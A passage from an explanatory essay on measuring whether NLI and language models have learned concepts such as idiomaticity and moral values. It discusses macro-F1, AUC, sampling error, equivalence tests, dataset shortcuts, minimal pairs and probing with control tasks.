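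AUC measures the ranking directly. Here it is the share of the 10,000 possible pairs of one idiomatic and one literal sentence in which the idiomatic one gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. The strict model ranks every pair correctly, so its AUC is 1.0. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, AUC would be about 0.5 whatever the class balance. An AUC well below 0.5 means the model has the order backwards, which could happen if someone mixed up the entailment and contradiction outputs.

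AUC requires the model's probabilities, not just its answers, and it can depend on whether the researcher includes neutral when computing them. It also doesn't reflect a real weakness of the strict model, which is of little use as it stands to somebody who needs idiom labels. But the idiom study claimed that the model had not learned a concept, and a model that ranks 200 sentences perfectly has plainly learned something that tracks that concept.

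A researcher can often correct the threshold without looking at individual labels. If they know that about half the sentences are idiomatic, they can answer yes for the highest-scoring half, which would raise the strict model's macro-F1 from 0.50 to 1.0.

### BART and RoBERTa on verbs

*ABSPYRAMID* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested the two NLI models from the idiom study on abstraction, with a similar result. In one task, the model judges whether a verb in a sentence falls under a more general verb, as "chase" falls under "follow". The test set has 5,934 verb pairs, about 53% of them valid.

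| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| BART-large-MNLI, zero-shot | 0.563 | 0.472 | 0.623 |
| RoBERTa-large-MNLI, zero-shot | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.613 |
| BART-large-MNLI, trained on labelled verb pairs | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.686 |

Both zero-shot models did worse than guessing on macro-F1, but BART still showed a weak ability to recognize when one verb is more general than another. It gave the valid pair a higher score than the invalid one 62% of the time, and the test set is so large that luck is a very unlikely explanation. The macro-F1 scores would prove, by the idiom study's reasoning, that neither model had this concept.

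The problem was a large excess of yes answers. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models answered yes, but it is possible to work it out. In a two-class test, every error lowers the F1 of both classes. If $A$ is accuracy and $M$ is macro-F1, this leads to

$$M = 1 - \frac{1-A}{(p+q)(2-p-q)}$$

Solving for $q$ shows that BART answered yes to about 88% of the verb pairs and RoBERTa to about 90%. (The equation also has a second solution, but it would give the models more correct yes answers than yes answers.)

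Training BART on labelled verb pairs raised its macro-F1 by 0.18 but its AUC by only 0.06. Much of the macro-F1 gain probably came from BART answering yes less often rather than learning more about verbs.

The formula implies that macro-F1 can never be higher than accuracy in a two-class test, so the two models in the idiom study were at least 51% and 50% accurate. If Jakhotiya and colleagues had also reported accuracy, readers could have used the formula to narrow the yes rate to at most two values and to tell whether a model was guessing or had a bad threshold.

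Wang and colleagues also report a more extreme result on another abstraction dataset. Falcon 7B, a language model without NLI training, had an accuracy of 0.594, a macro-F1 of 0.410 and an AUC of 0.612. But they list the same three numbers for Llama 2 7B. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the verb results are better evidence.

### How precise a score from 739 sentences is

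Even a well-placed threshold leaves sampling error. If the idiom study used all 739 development sentences, and each sentence were an independent test of the model, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy near 0.5 would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{739}} = 0.036$$

Because the classes are nearly equal in size, the margin for macro-F1 is about the same, as long as the model gives a reasonably even mix of answers. A score of 0.51 could then mean a true score anywhere from 0.47 to 0.55.

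But the sentences are not independent. They contain only 50 expressions, about 15 sentences for each. If a model responds to the words "gold mine" in much the same way wherever they appear, its mistakes on those sentences will tend to come together, and 15 sentences will contain less information than 15 sentences with different expressions. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

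where $m$ is the number of sentences per expression and $\rho$ is the correlation between being right on one sentence and being right on another with the same expression. Jakhotiya and colleagues didn't report anything from which to estimate $\rho$, so these are the margins for several assumed values:

| Correlation within an expression | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.047 |
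| 0.2 | 0.070 |
| 0.4 | 0.092 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the 739 sentences are worth about 200 independent ones, and the interval around 0.51 runs from 0.44 to 0.58.

Whether the correlation is positive depends on how evenly each expression's sentences are split between idiomatic and non-idiomatic uses. If every expression were idiomatic in exactly half of its sentences, a model that always answered yes for "gold mine" would be right half the time on that expression, and clustering would do no harm. But the dataset isn't that balanced. The competition's one-shot track supplied up to one idiomatic and one non-idiomatic example for each of 100 expressions, including all 50 in the development split. There are only 140 examples, so 60 expressions have just one kind, apparently because the other wasn't available. If an expression is nearly always idiomatic, a model that always gives it the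 same answer will be right or wrong on nearly all of its sentences.

Someone with the data can use a cluster bootstrap instead of guessing the correlation. They draw 50 expressions at random, with repeats allowed, keep all the sentences for each one drawn, and compute macro-F1. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Small test sets can make trained classifiers look like guessers too. Jakhotiya and colleagues combined the answers of three classifiers by vote, all trained on thousands of labelled sentences. On the 273 Portuguese development sentences, the classifiers scored 0.58, 0.62 and 0.63 individually, but the vote scored 0.53. The margin of error for that many sentences is 0.06 even before any correction for clustering, so 0.53 isn't significantly above 0.5, but this doesn't show that the three classifiers had learned nothing about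 idioms.

### "Not above chance" and "close to chance"

An ordinary significance test checks whether a score is too high to be plausible for a guessing model. If it isn't, the result is "not significantly above chance". This can happen because the model is guessing or because the test set is too small to show that it isn't. For example, a model that gets seven of ten sentences right would get this result.

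The idiom study needs the stronger claim that the models really were close to chance, which takes an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researcher decides how far from chance a score could be and still count as practically the same, say 0.05 either way. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a true score of 0.45 or less, and one to reject a true score of 0.55 or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the score is shown to be close to chance. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between 0.45 and 0.55. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.)

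The idiom study's scores pass or fail depending on the clustering:

| Score | 90% interval, independent sentences | 90% interval, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.54 (passes) | 0.45 to 0.57 (fails) |
| 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 (passes) | 0.44 to 0.56 (fails) |

Failing doesn't mean that the models were better than chance. It means that 50 expressions may be too few to show that they weren't.

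A researcher could also have tested the NLI models on the 4,491 training sentences from the competition's zero-shot track, since the models don't train on them. Together with the development split, that makes 5,230 sentences and 286 expressions. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the 90% margin would shrink from 0.059 to 0.024, and a score of 0.51 would pass comfortably. The English sentences alone would provide 3,793 sentences and 193 expressions, with a margin of 0.029.

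The margin of 0.05 is a judgment, and another researcher might reasonably choose 0.03 or 0.10. It should depend on the lowest score that would count as evidence that the model has learned the concept. The researcher has to choose it before seeing the results, because almost any result can pass with a margin chosen afterwards.

An equivalence test on macro-F1 also has the threshold problem. With enough sentences, the strict model that ranked everything perfectly would pass as "close to chance". A researcher who wants to show that a model's scores contain next to no information about idiomaticity should therefore run the equivalence test on AUC as well. Even then, how likely it is that the model lacks the concept depends on how well the test detects concepts that models do have.

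### What to report

A near-chance result needs more than one number. These would fit in a short paragraph and a small table:

- **Class balance and formula:** the number of sentences in each class, and which of the two macro-F1 formulas the researcher used.
- **Confusion matrix:** the four counts. Readers can compute accuracy, both versions of macro-F1 and the score for guessing at the same yes rate from them. Opitz also recommends reporting recall for each class, because it carries over better to datasets with a different class balance.
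- **AUC:** with a note on which probability the researcher used to rank the sentences.
- **Intervals by expression:** from a bootstrap that draws expressions, not single sentences.
- **Results by language:** a separate score for each language, as well as the pooled one.

A pooled score can hide a language on which a model performs near chance. Phelps and colleagues list scores for the competition's baseline, a multilingual BERT model trained on labelled English and Portuguese sentences. On expressions it hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.654 overall, but 0.707 on English, 0.680 on Portuguese and only 0.507 on Galician.

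In the idiom study, pooling English and Portuguese is less likely than a badly placed threshold to have hidden a strong English result. If an NLI model had scored 0.65 on the English development sentences and guessed on the Portuguese ones, with a sensible yes rate in both languages, its pooled score would have been about 0.59. A pooled score of 0.51 with guesses on Portuguese would require a score of about 0.52 on English. The Portuguese sentences may have lowered the scores somewhat, but a badly placed threshold could have lowered them much more.

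## What a score above chance shows

A score reliably above chance shows that a model's answers are related to the labels, but not why. A model might label a tweet as being about harm because it has learned the concept of harm, or because the tweet sounds angry. Studies of moral values and everyday preconditions had this problem with the same two NLI models that the idiom study used.

### Moral values in tweets

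In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory groups moral concerns into pairs of a value and its violation, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating. In *Uncovering Values*, Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues (2022) tested whether BART-large-MNLI could detect five of these pairs in 6,075 tweets. Each tweet was a premise, and the hypotheses came from the names of the values and violations plus "non-moral". A label counted only if it scored at least 0.90.

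The scores are F1 for one label at a time, and the best way to guess on that measure is to always answer yes. If a share $p$ of the tweets has the label, always answering yes scores $2p/(1+p)$. The table compares BART with this strategy on seven of the eleven labels, using approximate shares that follow from the paper's random baseline:

| Label | Always yes | BART | BART with emotion sentences |
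|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Harm | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Loyalty | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Care | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Authority | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Purity | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Non-moral | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

BART beat the best guess on all ten values and violations, with a wide margin on fairness. Asprino and colleagues concluded that NLI models can learn abstract concepts about social values even when no one intended them to.

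The last column counts every label BART assigned in either its first run or a second one, which added sentences about each tweet's emotion, such as "This is positive". The average F1 across all labels, weighted by how common each label is, rose from 0.35 to 0.45, but no moral label's F1 changed by more than 0.01. The gain came from "non-moral", whose F1 of 0.62 is about what a model would get by calling every tweet non-moral. The reported precision and recall imply that BART called about 85% of the tweets non-moral.

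Asprino and colleagues also built a system that looks up links between words and moral values in a knowledge graph. It labelled a tweet about terrorism as purity because the tweet mentioned Muslims and the graph connects religion with purity. It averaged 0.44, so a system based on such links can do about as well overall as the best NLI version. But it scored only 0.13 on fairness, so these links don't explain BART's best result.

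### Moral values on Reddit

Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) compared RoBERTa-large-MNLI with GPT-3 Davinci on 12,864 Reddit comments in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* The hypothesis was "This text conveys the moral values of ...", followed by a value or violation. They dropped contradiction, whereas the Hugging Face pipeline drops neutral, and accepted a label if entailment was at least as probable as neutral. A comment with no accepted label counted as non-moral.

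The NLI model's weighted F1 was 0.62 on comments about everyday life, 0.58 on US politics and 0.69 on French politics. GPT-3 scored 0.66, 0.59 and 0.69. Bulla and colleagues called the NLI model competitive, but the scores for single labels on the everyday comments look quite different:

| Label | Comments | Always yes | NLI model | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 2,278 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
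| Care | 708 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Fairness | 510 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Loyalty | 105 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Purity | 102 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Authority | 74 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The non-moral class accounts for about 80% of the NLI model's weighted average of 0.62. Without that class, the weighted averages would be about 0.31 for the NLI model and 0.43 for GPT-3. On the two political collections, the NLI model's F1 for "non-moral" was no higher than it would be if every comment were labeled non-moral.

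The result for care is better evidence that the model had learned something relevant. For fairness, RoBERTa scored below the always-yes strategy here, although fairness was BART's best label on tweets. The comments contain enough information to do better, since classifiers trained on the political comments scored 0.50 and 0.52 for fairness on the everyday comments. The two zero-shot studies used different models, hypotheses, decision rules and platforms, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. Neither score is a good measure of how well NLI models in general have learned the concept of fairness.

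A later study, *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025), left "non-moral" out of the average because that label was common and easy. On 5,594 comments, the NLI model's best F1 was 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the smallest Llama model, 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4. The researchers suggest that the NLI model did worst because it is small and trained specifically for entailment.

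They also compared the models with people by scoring each annotator of the everyday comments against the majority of the others. The annotators had an average F1 of 0.59, GPT-4 had 0.66 and the NLI model had 0.27. GPT-4 can score higher than individual annotators because the majority's answer counts as correct, and one person often disagrees with the majority. The annotators scored 0.73 on care but only 0.21 on authority. They presumably know what authority is, so a model's low score on a label that annotators often disagree on is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the concept.

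One version of the test is especially relevant to the idiom study because its first step used the single word "moral" as the hypothesis. The reported scores imply that about 36% of the comments had moral content. When the NLI model answered yes, it was right 45% of the time, so its answers had some relation to the labels even with a one-word hypothesis. Its accuracy was still 0.62, slightly lower than the 0.64 it would have scored by always answering no.

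### Preconditions of everyday events

In *PaCo* (Qasemi, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021), the concept is a precondition, a circumstance that makes something possible or impossible, and the hypotheses don't name it. Paid workers wrote preconditions for everyday statements, and 12,400 remained after quality checks. The precondition is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. For example, "We are in a desert" contradicts "A net is used for catching fish".

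Without further training, BART-large-MNLI had a macro-F1 of 0.48 and RoBERTa-large-MNLI had 0.47, both just below the random baseline of 0.50. Three DeBERTa models scored 0.36 or 0.37. Always answering entailment would score 0.35, because about 53% of the pairs are entailments, so the DeBERTa models probably gave one answer nearly every time. A computer science graduate student scored 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs. BART did best on statements about what things are used for, where it still scored only 0.51.

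Training on PaCo raised the scores of these five models to between 0.90 and 0.94. Qasemi and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting patterns in how the workers wrote rather than reasoning about preconditions. They also made a multiple-choice version and filtered it to remove such patterns. The best trained model scored 0.68 on it, and the human expert scored 0.92.

There is also evidence against their suspicion. When they trained RoBERTa on a different dataset, in which sentences strengthen or weaken a conclusion, it scored 0.83 on PaCo. Patterns found only in PaCo can't explain that result, although the two datasets may share some. Training on a third dataset, with 88,000 examples of related kinds of knowledge, left the score at 0.48.

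### Other explanations for a good score

A model can score well on a concept without having learned it in at least five ways:

- **Associated words:** The model matches related words. In the multiple-choice version of PaCo, a model chose "Your car is out of fuel" as something that makes it possible for gas to provide energy. Cars, fuel and gas go together, but the answer is backwards.
- **Topic:** A model might label every text about the police as being about authority, including one about police pensions.
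- **Sentiment:** Harm and cheating usually come with negative language, so a model could detect them partly by tone.
- **Construction of the dataset:** The way researchers collected or wrote the examples may make the positive ones easy to recognise.
- **Test data seen in training:** The model may have met the examples together with their labels.

The experiment with emotion sentences gives some support to the sentiment explanation. When Asprino and colleagues used only the run with the added sentences, BART's F1 for authority fell from 0.21 to 0.07, although the tweets' moral content was the same. But the extra sentences may simply have interfered with the classification.

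The last explanation is unlikely for BART and RoBERTa, the two models in the idiom study, because both date from 2019, before anyone had published the idiom or precondition datasets. That explanation is much harder to rule out for recent models, whose developers could draw on years of public datasets.

### Hiding the expression or its context

One way to find out whether a dataset gives away its answers is to remove information that a model should need. Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, trained BERT to recognise metaphors and idioms under three conditions. It saw the whole sentence with the expression marked, the expression alone, or the sentence with the expression hidden. These are macro-F1 scores for four of their datasets, with no expression appearing in both the training and the test data:

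| Dataset | Whole sentence | Expression only | Expression hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| English idioms from the SemEval competition | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Verbs in news sentences (TroFi) | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Nouns in sentences written for psychology experiments (CARD_N) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Metaphors and literal uses sampled from a fully annotated corpus | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

On the idiom data, a classifier that saw only an expression such as "gold mine" came fairly close to one that saw the whole sentence. On the competition's own training and test split, the gap was even smaller, 0.78 against 0.82. The first classifier hadn't seen the test expressions in training, so it must have learned what kinds of compound are usually idiomatic.

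In a zero-shot test, an NLI model might answer yes whenever "night owl" appears, because it learned in pretraining that the phrase is nearly always idiomatic. It could then score well above 0.5 without using the rest of the sentence. The model would have learned something about idioms, but not how to tell an idiomatic use from a literal one.

The CARD_N dataset uses every noun once literally and once metaphorically, so the noun alone doesn't help. But hiding the noun hardly lowered the score, so the rest of the sentence was enough to predict most of the answers. Boisson and colleagues attribute this to how such datasets are made. Hiding part of the input lowered the score more in their sample from the annotated corpus, where they took literal uses of the same expressions wherever possible.

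A good score with the expression hidden doesn't always mean the data are flawed, though. Boisson and colleagues give the example "The latest developments move us closer to a dark age". A reader who couldn't see "dark" might still guess that the missing word was a metaphor. They say that testing people under the same conditions would help separate natural clues from artificial ones.

### Word overlap and metaphors

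The word-overlap shortcut can also raise scores on figurative language. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* compares seven prompted models on entailment questions with metaphors and on the same questions with literal paraphrases. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 92.1% accuracy with the metaphors and 85.9% with the paraphrases. If metaphors were the main difficulty, accuracy should have been higher with the paraphrases.

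The premise and hypothesis often overlapped more in the original metaphor questions than in the paraphrased ones, because researchers had written many of the originals by changing only a word or two. In one dataset, turning the premise into the hypothesis took an average of 6 single-character changes with the metaphors and 24 with the paraphrases. Qwen's accuracy was 95.4% on the metaphors and 88.6% on the paraphrases. The paper concludes that overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does.

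That conclusion is too strong for correlational evidence. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some changed the meaning. One replaced "muse" with "model", so the hypothesis "She was Chanel's muse" no longer followed, and Qwen's correct answer counted as an error. Overlap also doesn't explain some differences between datasets. Qwen was 90.5% accurate on naturally written text that needed 101 changes on average, but only 85.2% on a dataset that needed 27. Paraphrases written by people and matched for overlap would give a fairer comparison.

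This kind of word overlap is mainly a problem for hypotheses about a text's content, because a hypothesis about its language, such as "This text contains an idiom", shares few words with any ordinary sentence.

### A minimal pair with "gold mine"

A minimal pair is two examples that are as similar as possible except that one has the property under test. Here is one, with a third sentence as an extra control:

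1. The mining company's customer list is a gold mine.
2. The mining company's oldest site is a gold mine.
3. The mining company's customer list is a long document.

For the first two, the hypothesis is "In this text, 'gold mine' is an idiom." For the third, "long document" replaces "gold mine". Only the first should get a yes. Models that rely on something simpler would give different patterns of answers:

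| What the model relies on | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the sentence uses the expression | Yes | No | No |
| The expression alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rest of the sentence alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| The topic of mining companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third sentence is there because of the CARD_N result. Without that sentence, a model could get the pair right by treating anything said about a customer list as idiomatic.

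A researcher can score the pair without a decision threshold by counting it as correct if the model gives sentence 1 a higher entailment probability than sentence 2. Random guessing would be correct half the time, so one correct pair is weak evidence. But a researcher could write a pair for each of the 50 expressions in the competition's development split, and random guessing would get 32 or more of those pairs right only about 3% of the time.

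Even a perfect result would not show whether the model recognises idioms in particular or figurative language in general. A related but false hypothesis, such as "In this text, 'gold mine' is a proverb", can help test this. If sentence 1 scores as high with "proverb" as with "idiom", the model is probably responding to something broader than idiomaticity. The hate speech models failed a similar check when hypotheses about the wrong group worked as well as those about the right one.

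Three more checks cover explanations that a few pairs can't rule out:

- **Shuffled words:** Putting the words in random order, as Ma and colleagues did, shows whether the score depends on word order.
- **New expressions:** A dictionary or website may have told the model that "gold mine" is an idiom. Newly coined figurative expressions would show whether it can go beyond such lists.
- **A second domain:** Cues in news articles may be missing from fiction or online comments. A model that has learned the concept should still do reasonably well there, provided that people also agree on the labels.

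### Defining a concept and applying it

A model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to define the concepts, then decide whether something was an example, produce an example, and edit one.

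The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured each model's errors in using the concepts it had defined correctly, which they call the potemkin rate. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Some of the examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them before.

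One argument starts from why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who can define a haiku correctly can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same questions don't rule those out, and a correct definition is much weaker evidence that a model understands the concept.

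The 0.55 is twice the models' error rate on the classification task. Guessing is right half the time on this task, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance. The models were therefore wrong about 27.5% of the time. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. The doubled figure does show how the models' error rate compares with that of guessing, but readers could easily mistake it for a plain error rate.

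A more basic objection is that people can also recite a definition and misapply it. A student may define "sunk cost fallacy" correctly and still misjudge whether a Reddit post is an example. The gap is evidence of a problem specific to language models only if people who give correct definitions make far fewer mistakes on the same examples. The seven models are also old, and newer ones may have a smaller gap.

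One of the paper's examples also allows a milder interpretation. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. It seems the model could apply the concept when judging a poem but not when writing one.

Zero-shot NLI tests only whether a model can judge if a concept applies. If BART passed every check with "gold mine" and similar expressions, that would be good evidence that it can tell idiomatic uses from literal ones. We would need separate tests to find out whether it could also explain what an idiom is or use one correctly.

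## Looking for the same concept by other methods

In the NLI test, BART and RoBERTa showed no sign of having learned anything about idioms. Other methods, applied to related models and often to similar sentences, give scores between 0.7 and 0.9. Before testing, most of these methods train either the language model itself or a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. The more training a method adds, the less a high score shows about what the model had learned from ordinary text.

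### Thousands of labelled examples

Jakhotiya and colleagues trained several pretrained models on the competition's labelled sentences and tested them on expressions missing from the training data. Their best system had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on the 2,342 test sentences, with 0.79 on English, 0.72 on Portuguese and 0.56 on Galician, which had no training sentences. The same team found no concept of idiomaticity with NLI, but their classifiers recognised idiomatic uses of unfamiliar expressions fairly well.

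That comparison is loose, because the trained models and the NLI models are different ones. The dataset's creators provide a closer comparison. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues trained English BERT-base, a smaller model than either NLI model, and tested it on unseen expressions in two splits. One was the development split, which the NLI check probably used. These are the macro-F1 scores for four kinds of input:

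| What BERT receives | Development split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| The target sentence | 0.724 | 0.688 |
| The target sentence and its neighbours | 0.717 | 0.797 |
| The target sentence and the expression | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| All of these | 0.779 | 0.774 |

BERT scored about 0.7 when given only the target sentence, so a model can do well on this data even when the input doesn't specify which expression to judge. Naming the expression helped on both splits. Adding the neighbouring sentences raised the score on one split by 0.11 and slightly lowered it on the other. Each split has only 30 English expressions, so chance may explain much of that difference.

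Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues report that the best entry in the competition scored 0.890 on unseen expressions, and the next two scored 0.850 and 0.774. The winning team experimented with which words to blank out in pretraining and made extra training examples, for instance by translating sentences into another language and back.

These models may have learned the distinction from the 4,491 labelled examples, or they may already have had it and needed the labels only to identify which distinction the task required. Testing on unseen expressions rules out simple memorising, and 236 expressions seem too few for a model to learn from scratch what figurative meaning is. But a classifier can score well above chance with much less than a concept of idiomaticity.

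A classifier could score fairly well by labelling every proper noun non-idiomatic and everything else idiomatic. Proper nouns are easy to recognise because they are usually capitalised. On the English development sentences, a classifier that applied this rule perfectly would have an F1 of 0.68 on the idiomatic class and 0.56 on the non-idiomatic class. Its macro-F1 would be 0.62, even though it couldn't distinguish ordinary literal uses from idiomatic ones. The team in third place reported large improvements from adding a system that recognises names.

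Another way is to learn which kinds of compound are usually idiomatic. Boisson and colleagues found that a classifier can achieve most of its performance on this data this way, without using the rest of the sentence.

One team used third-party resources instead of training sentences to detect idiomatic expressions. It looked up translations in multilingual dictionaries, on the theory that the words of an idiomatic expression are less likely to match their usual translations, and used a grammatical tagger to find proper nouns. The team scored 0.665, slightly higher than the organisers' trained baseline (0.654).

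A useful control would be to train the same network from random weights and compare its score with the pretrained network's. The difference would measure what pretraining contributes, but that might be general knowledge of words and grammar that makes idiomaticity easier to learn, rather than knowledge of idiomaticity itself.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also tested a task that resembles judging a hypothesis about content. The trained model received a sentence and a possible meaning of an expression in it, such as "source of fortune" for "gold mine", and judged whether the meaning was right. On unseen expressions, XLNet scored 0.875 in English and XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.778 in Portuguese. The same models scored 0.832 and 0.579 when they were given the expression and had to label its use as idiomatic or not. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues warn against comparing the two tasks directly, but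 the Portuguese gap is large enough to suggest that the question about meaning was easier.

In the competition's one-shot track, which provided one labelled example of each use, Jakhotiya and colleagues' score rose from 0.72 to 0.82, and their Galician score from 0.56 to 0.79. The organisers found that methods that did well on one track tended to do badly on the other. One team came second with the examples and 17th without them. The organisers compare this to people, who may sense that an unfamiliar phrase sounds like an idiom but remember a familiar one. A test for a general concept needs unfamiliar expressions, because a model can handle familiar ones from memory.

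### Ten, a hundred or a thousand examples

If a pretrained model already separates idiomatic from literal uses, a handful of examples should be enough to show it which distinction a researcher wants. Phelps, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Approaches for Idiomaticity Detection*, varied the number of examples with a method called pattern-exploiting training (PET). It turns classification into the fill-in-the-blank exercise that BERT knows from pretraining:

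1. The researcher writes a pattern with a blank, such as "[expression] is ___ literal", and picks a word for each class. Here "actually" stands for literal and "not" for idiomatic.
2. A copy of BERT trains on the few labelled sentences, each followed by the pattern, until it puts the right word in the blank.
3. The researcher repeats this with other patterns, and the resulting models together label a larger set of unlabelled sentences.
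4. A final classifier trains on those machine-made labels.

Phelps and colleagues used multilingual BERT with five patterns and 3,000 unlabelled sentences, and tested on expressions that were absent from the labelled data. The last row of the table is the competition's baseline, which is multilingual BERT with ordinary training.

| Labelled examples | English | Portuguese | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
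| 10 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 4,491, ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

With ten examples, the English score looks just like the NLI result. With 100, the same pretrained model reached 0.68, nearly as high as with ordinary training on all the data. Because so few added examples produced such a large gain, BERT probably already had much of the relevant information. Some of the gain could still come from simple cues such as capital letters.

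The Portuguese and Galician scores for ten examples are far below 0.5, most likely because the model kept choosing the rarer label. A model that gives every sentence the same answer scores 0.21 if that answer is right for 26% of them, so scores this low don't mean that the model understood idioms less well than random guessing would suggest.

Naming the expression helped here as well. On a separate English split, with 1,000 labelled examples, two generic patterns scored 0.64 and 0.69, three that named the expression scored between 0.74 and 0.76, and all five together scored 0.78. But in Portuguese, every pattern scored between 0.53 and 0.57, whether or not it named the expression.

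Phelps and colleagues looked for the cause of the weak results outside English, but it remains unclear. The patterns were all in English, but translating one into Portuguese and Galician slightly lowered the scores in those languages. Replacing multilingual BERT with a Portuguese BERT made almost no difference when both models were trained on Portuguese alone (0.46 against 0.45).

They also gave BERT better representations of the test expressions, which a second model computed from 150 unlabelled sentences per expression. This system scored 0.78 in English, compared with 0.71 for the baseline, but only 0.50 in Portuguese. They take the English result as a sign that representing an idiom's meaning well helps a model detect it. But their English system used an English-only BERT, while the baseline used a multilingual one, so the change of model may explain part of the gain.

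Overall, they believe that pretrained models encode enough information related to idiomaticity to infer it from relatively little data, but don't encode idiomaticity itself. This is plausible, and weaker than Jakhotiya and colleagues' claim of "no semantically learnt concept". It is hard to test with classification scores, though, because a model that encodes idiomaticity and one that infers it from related information could learn equally fast.

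### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property directly from a model's internal representations. To build one for idiomaticity, a researcher runs labelled sentences through a pretrained model, saves the vectors it computes for each expression or sentence, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from those vectors, keeping the model's weights fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information that separates idiomatic from literal uses.

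Probing a model's vectors needs no hypothesis and no NLI training. But the probe is trained on labels, so it might learn the task instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vectors preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data could learn any task from them.

Their solution is a control task, which a probe can only solve by memorising. They used part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No model could have learned these tags in pretraining. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

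| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was nearly as good at learning nonsense tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the vectors, which came from an older pretrained model called ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably help.

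Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects to control tasks in which a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, since in real English it can be either. The best model for such a task only memorises, so the task may be too unlike language to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that works through prompts was 74.5% accurate on random tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe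 in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

Control tasks are still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, treats low selectivity as inconclusive. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited irrelevant features, but it doesn't show that the property is missing.

Some recent controls test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.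 All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

The same design would suit idioms, with the expression in place of the position. A researcher would shuffle the labels among the sentences that contain "gold mine", among those that contain "night owl", and so on. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn which expressions are usually idiomatic. If a probe trained on the true labels did much better, it would have to be using differences between sentences with the same expression.

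### Idioms in BERT's vectors

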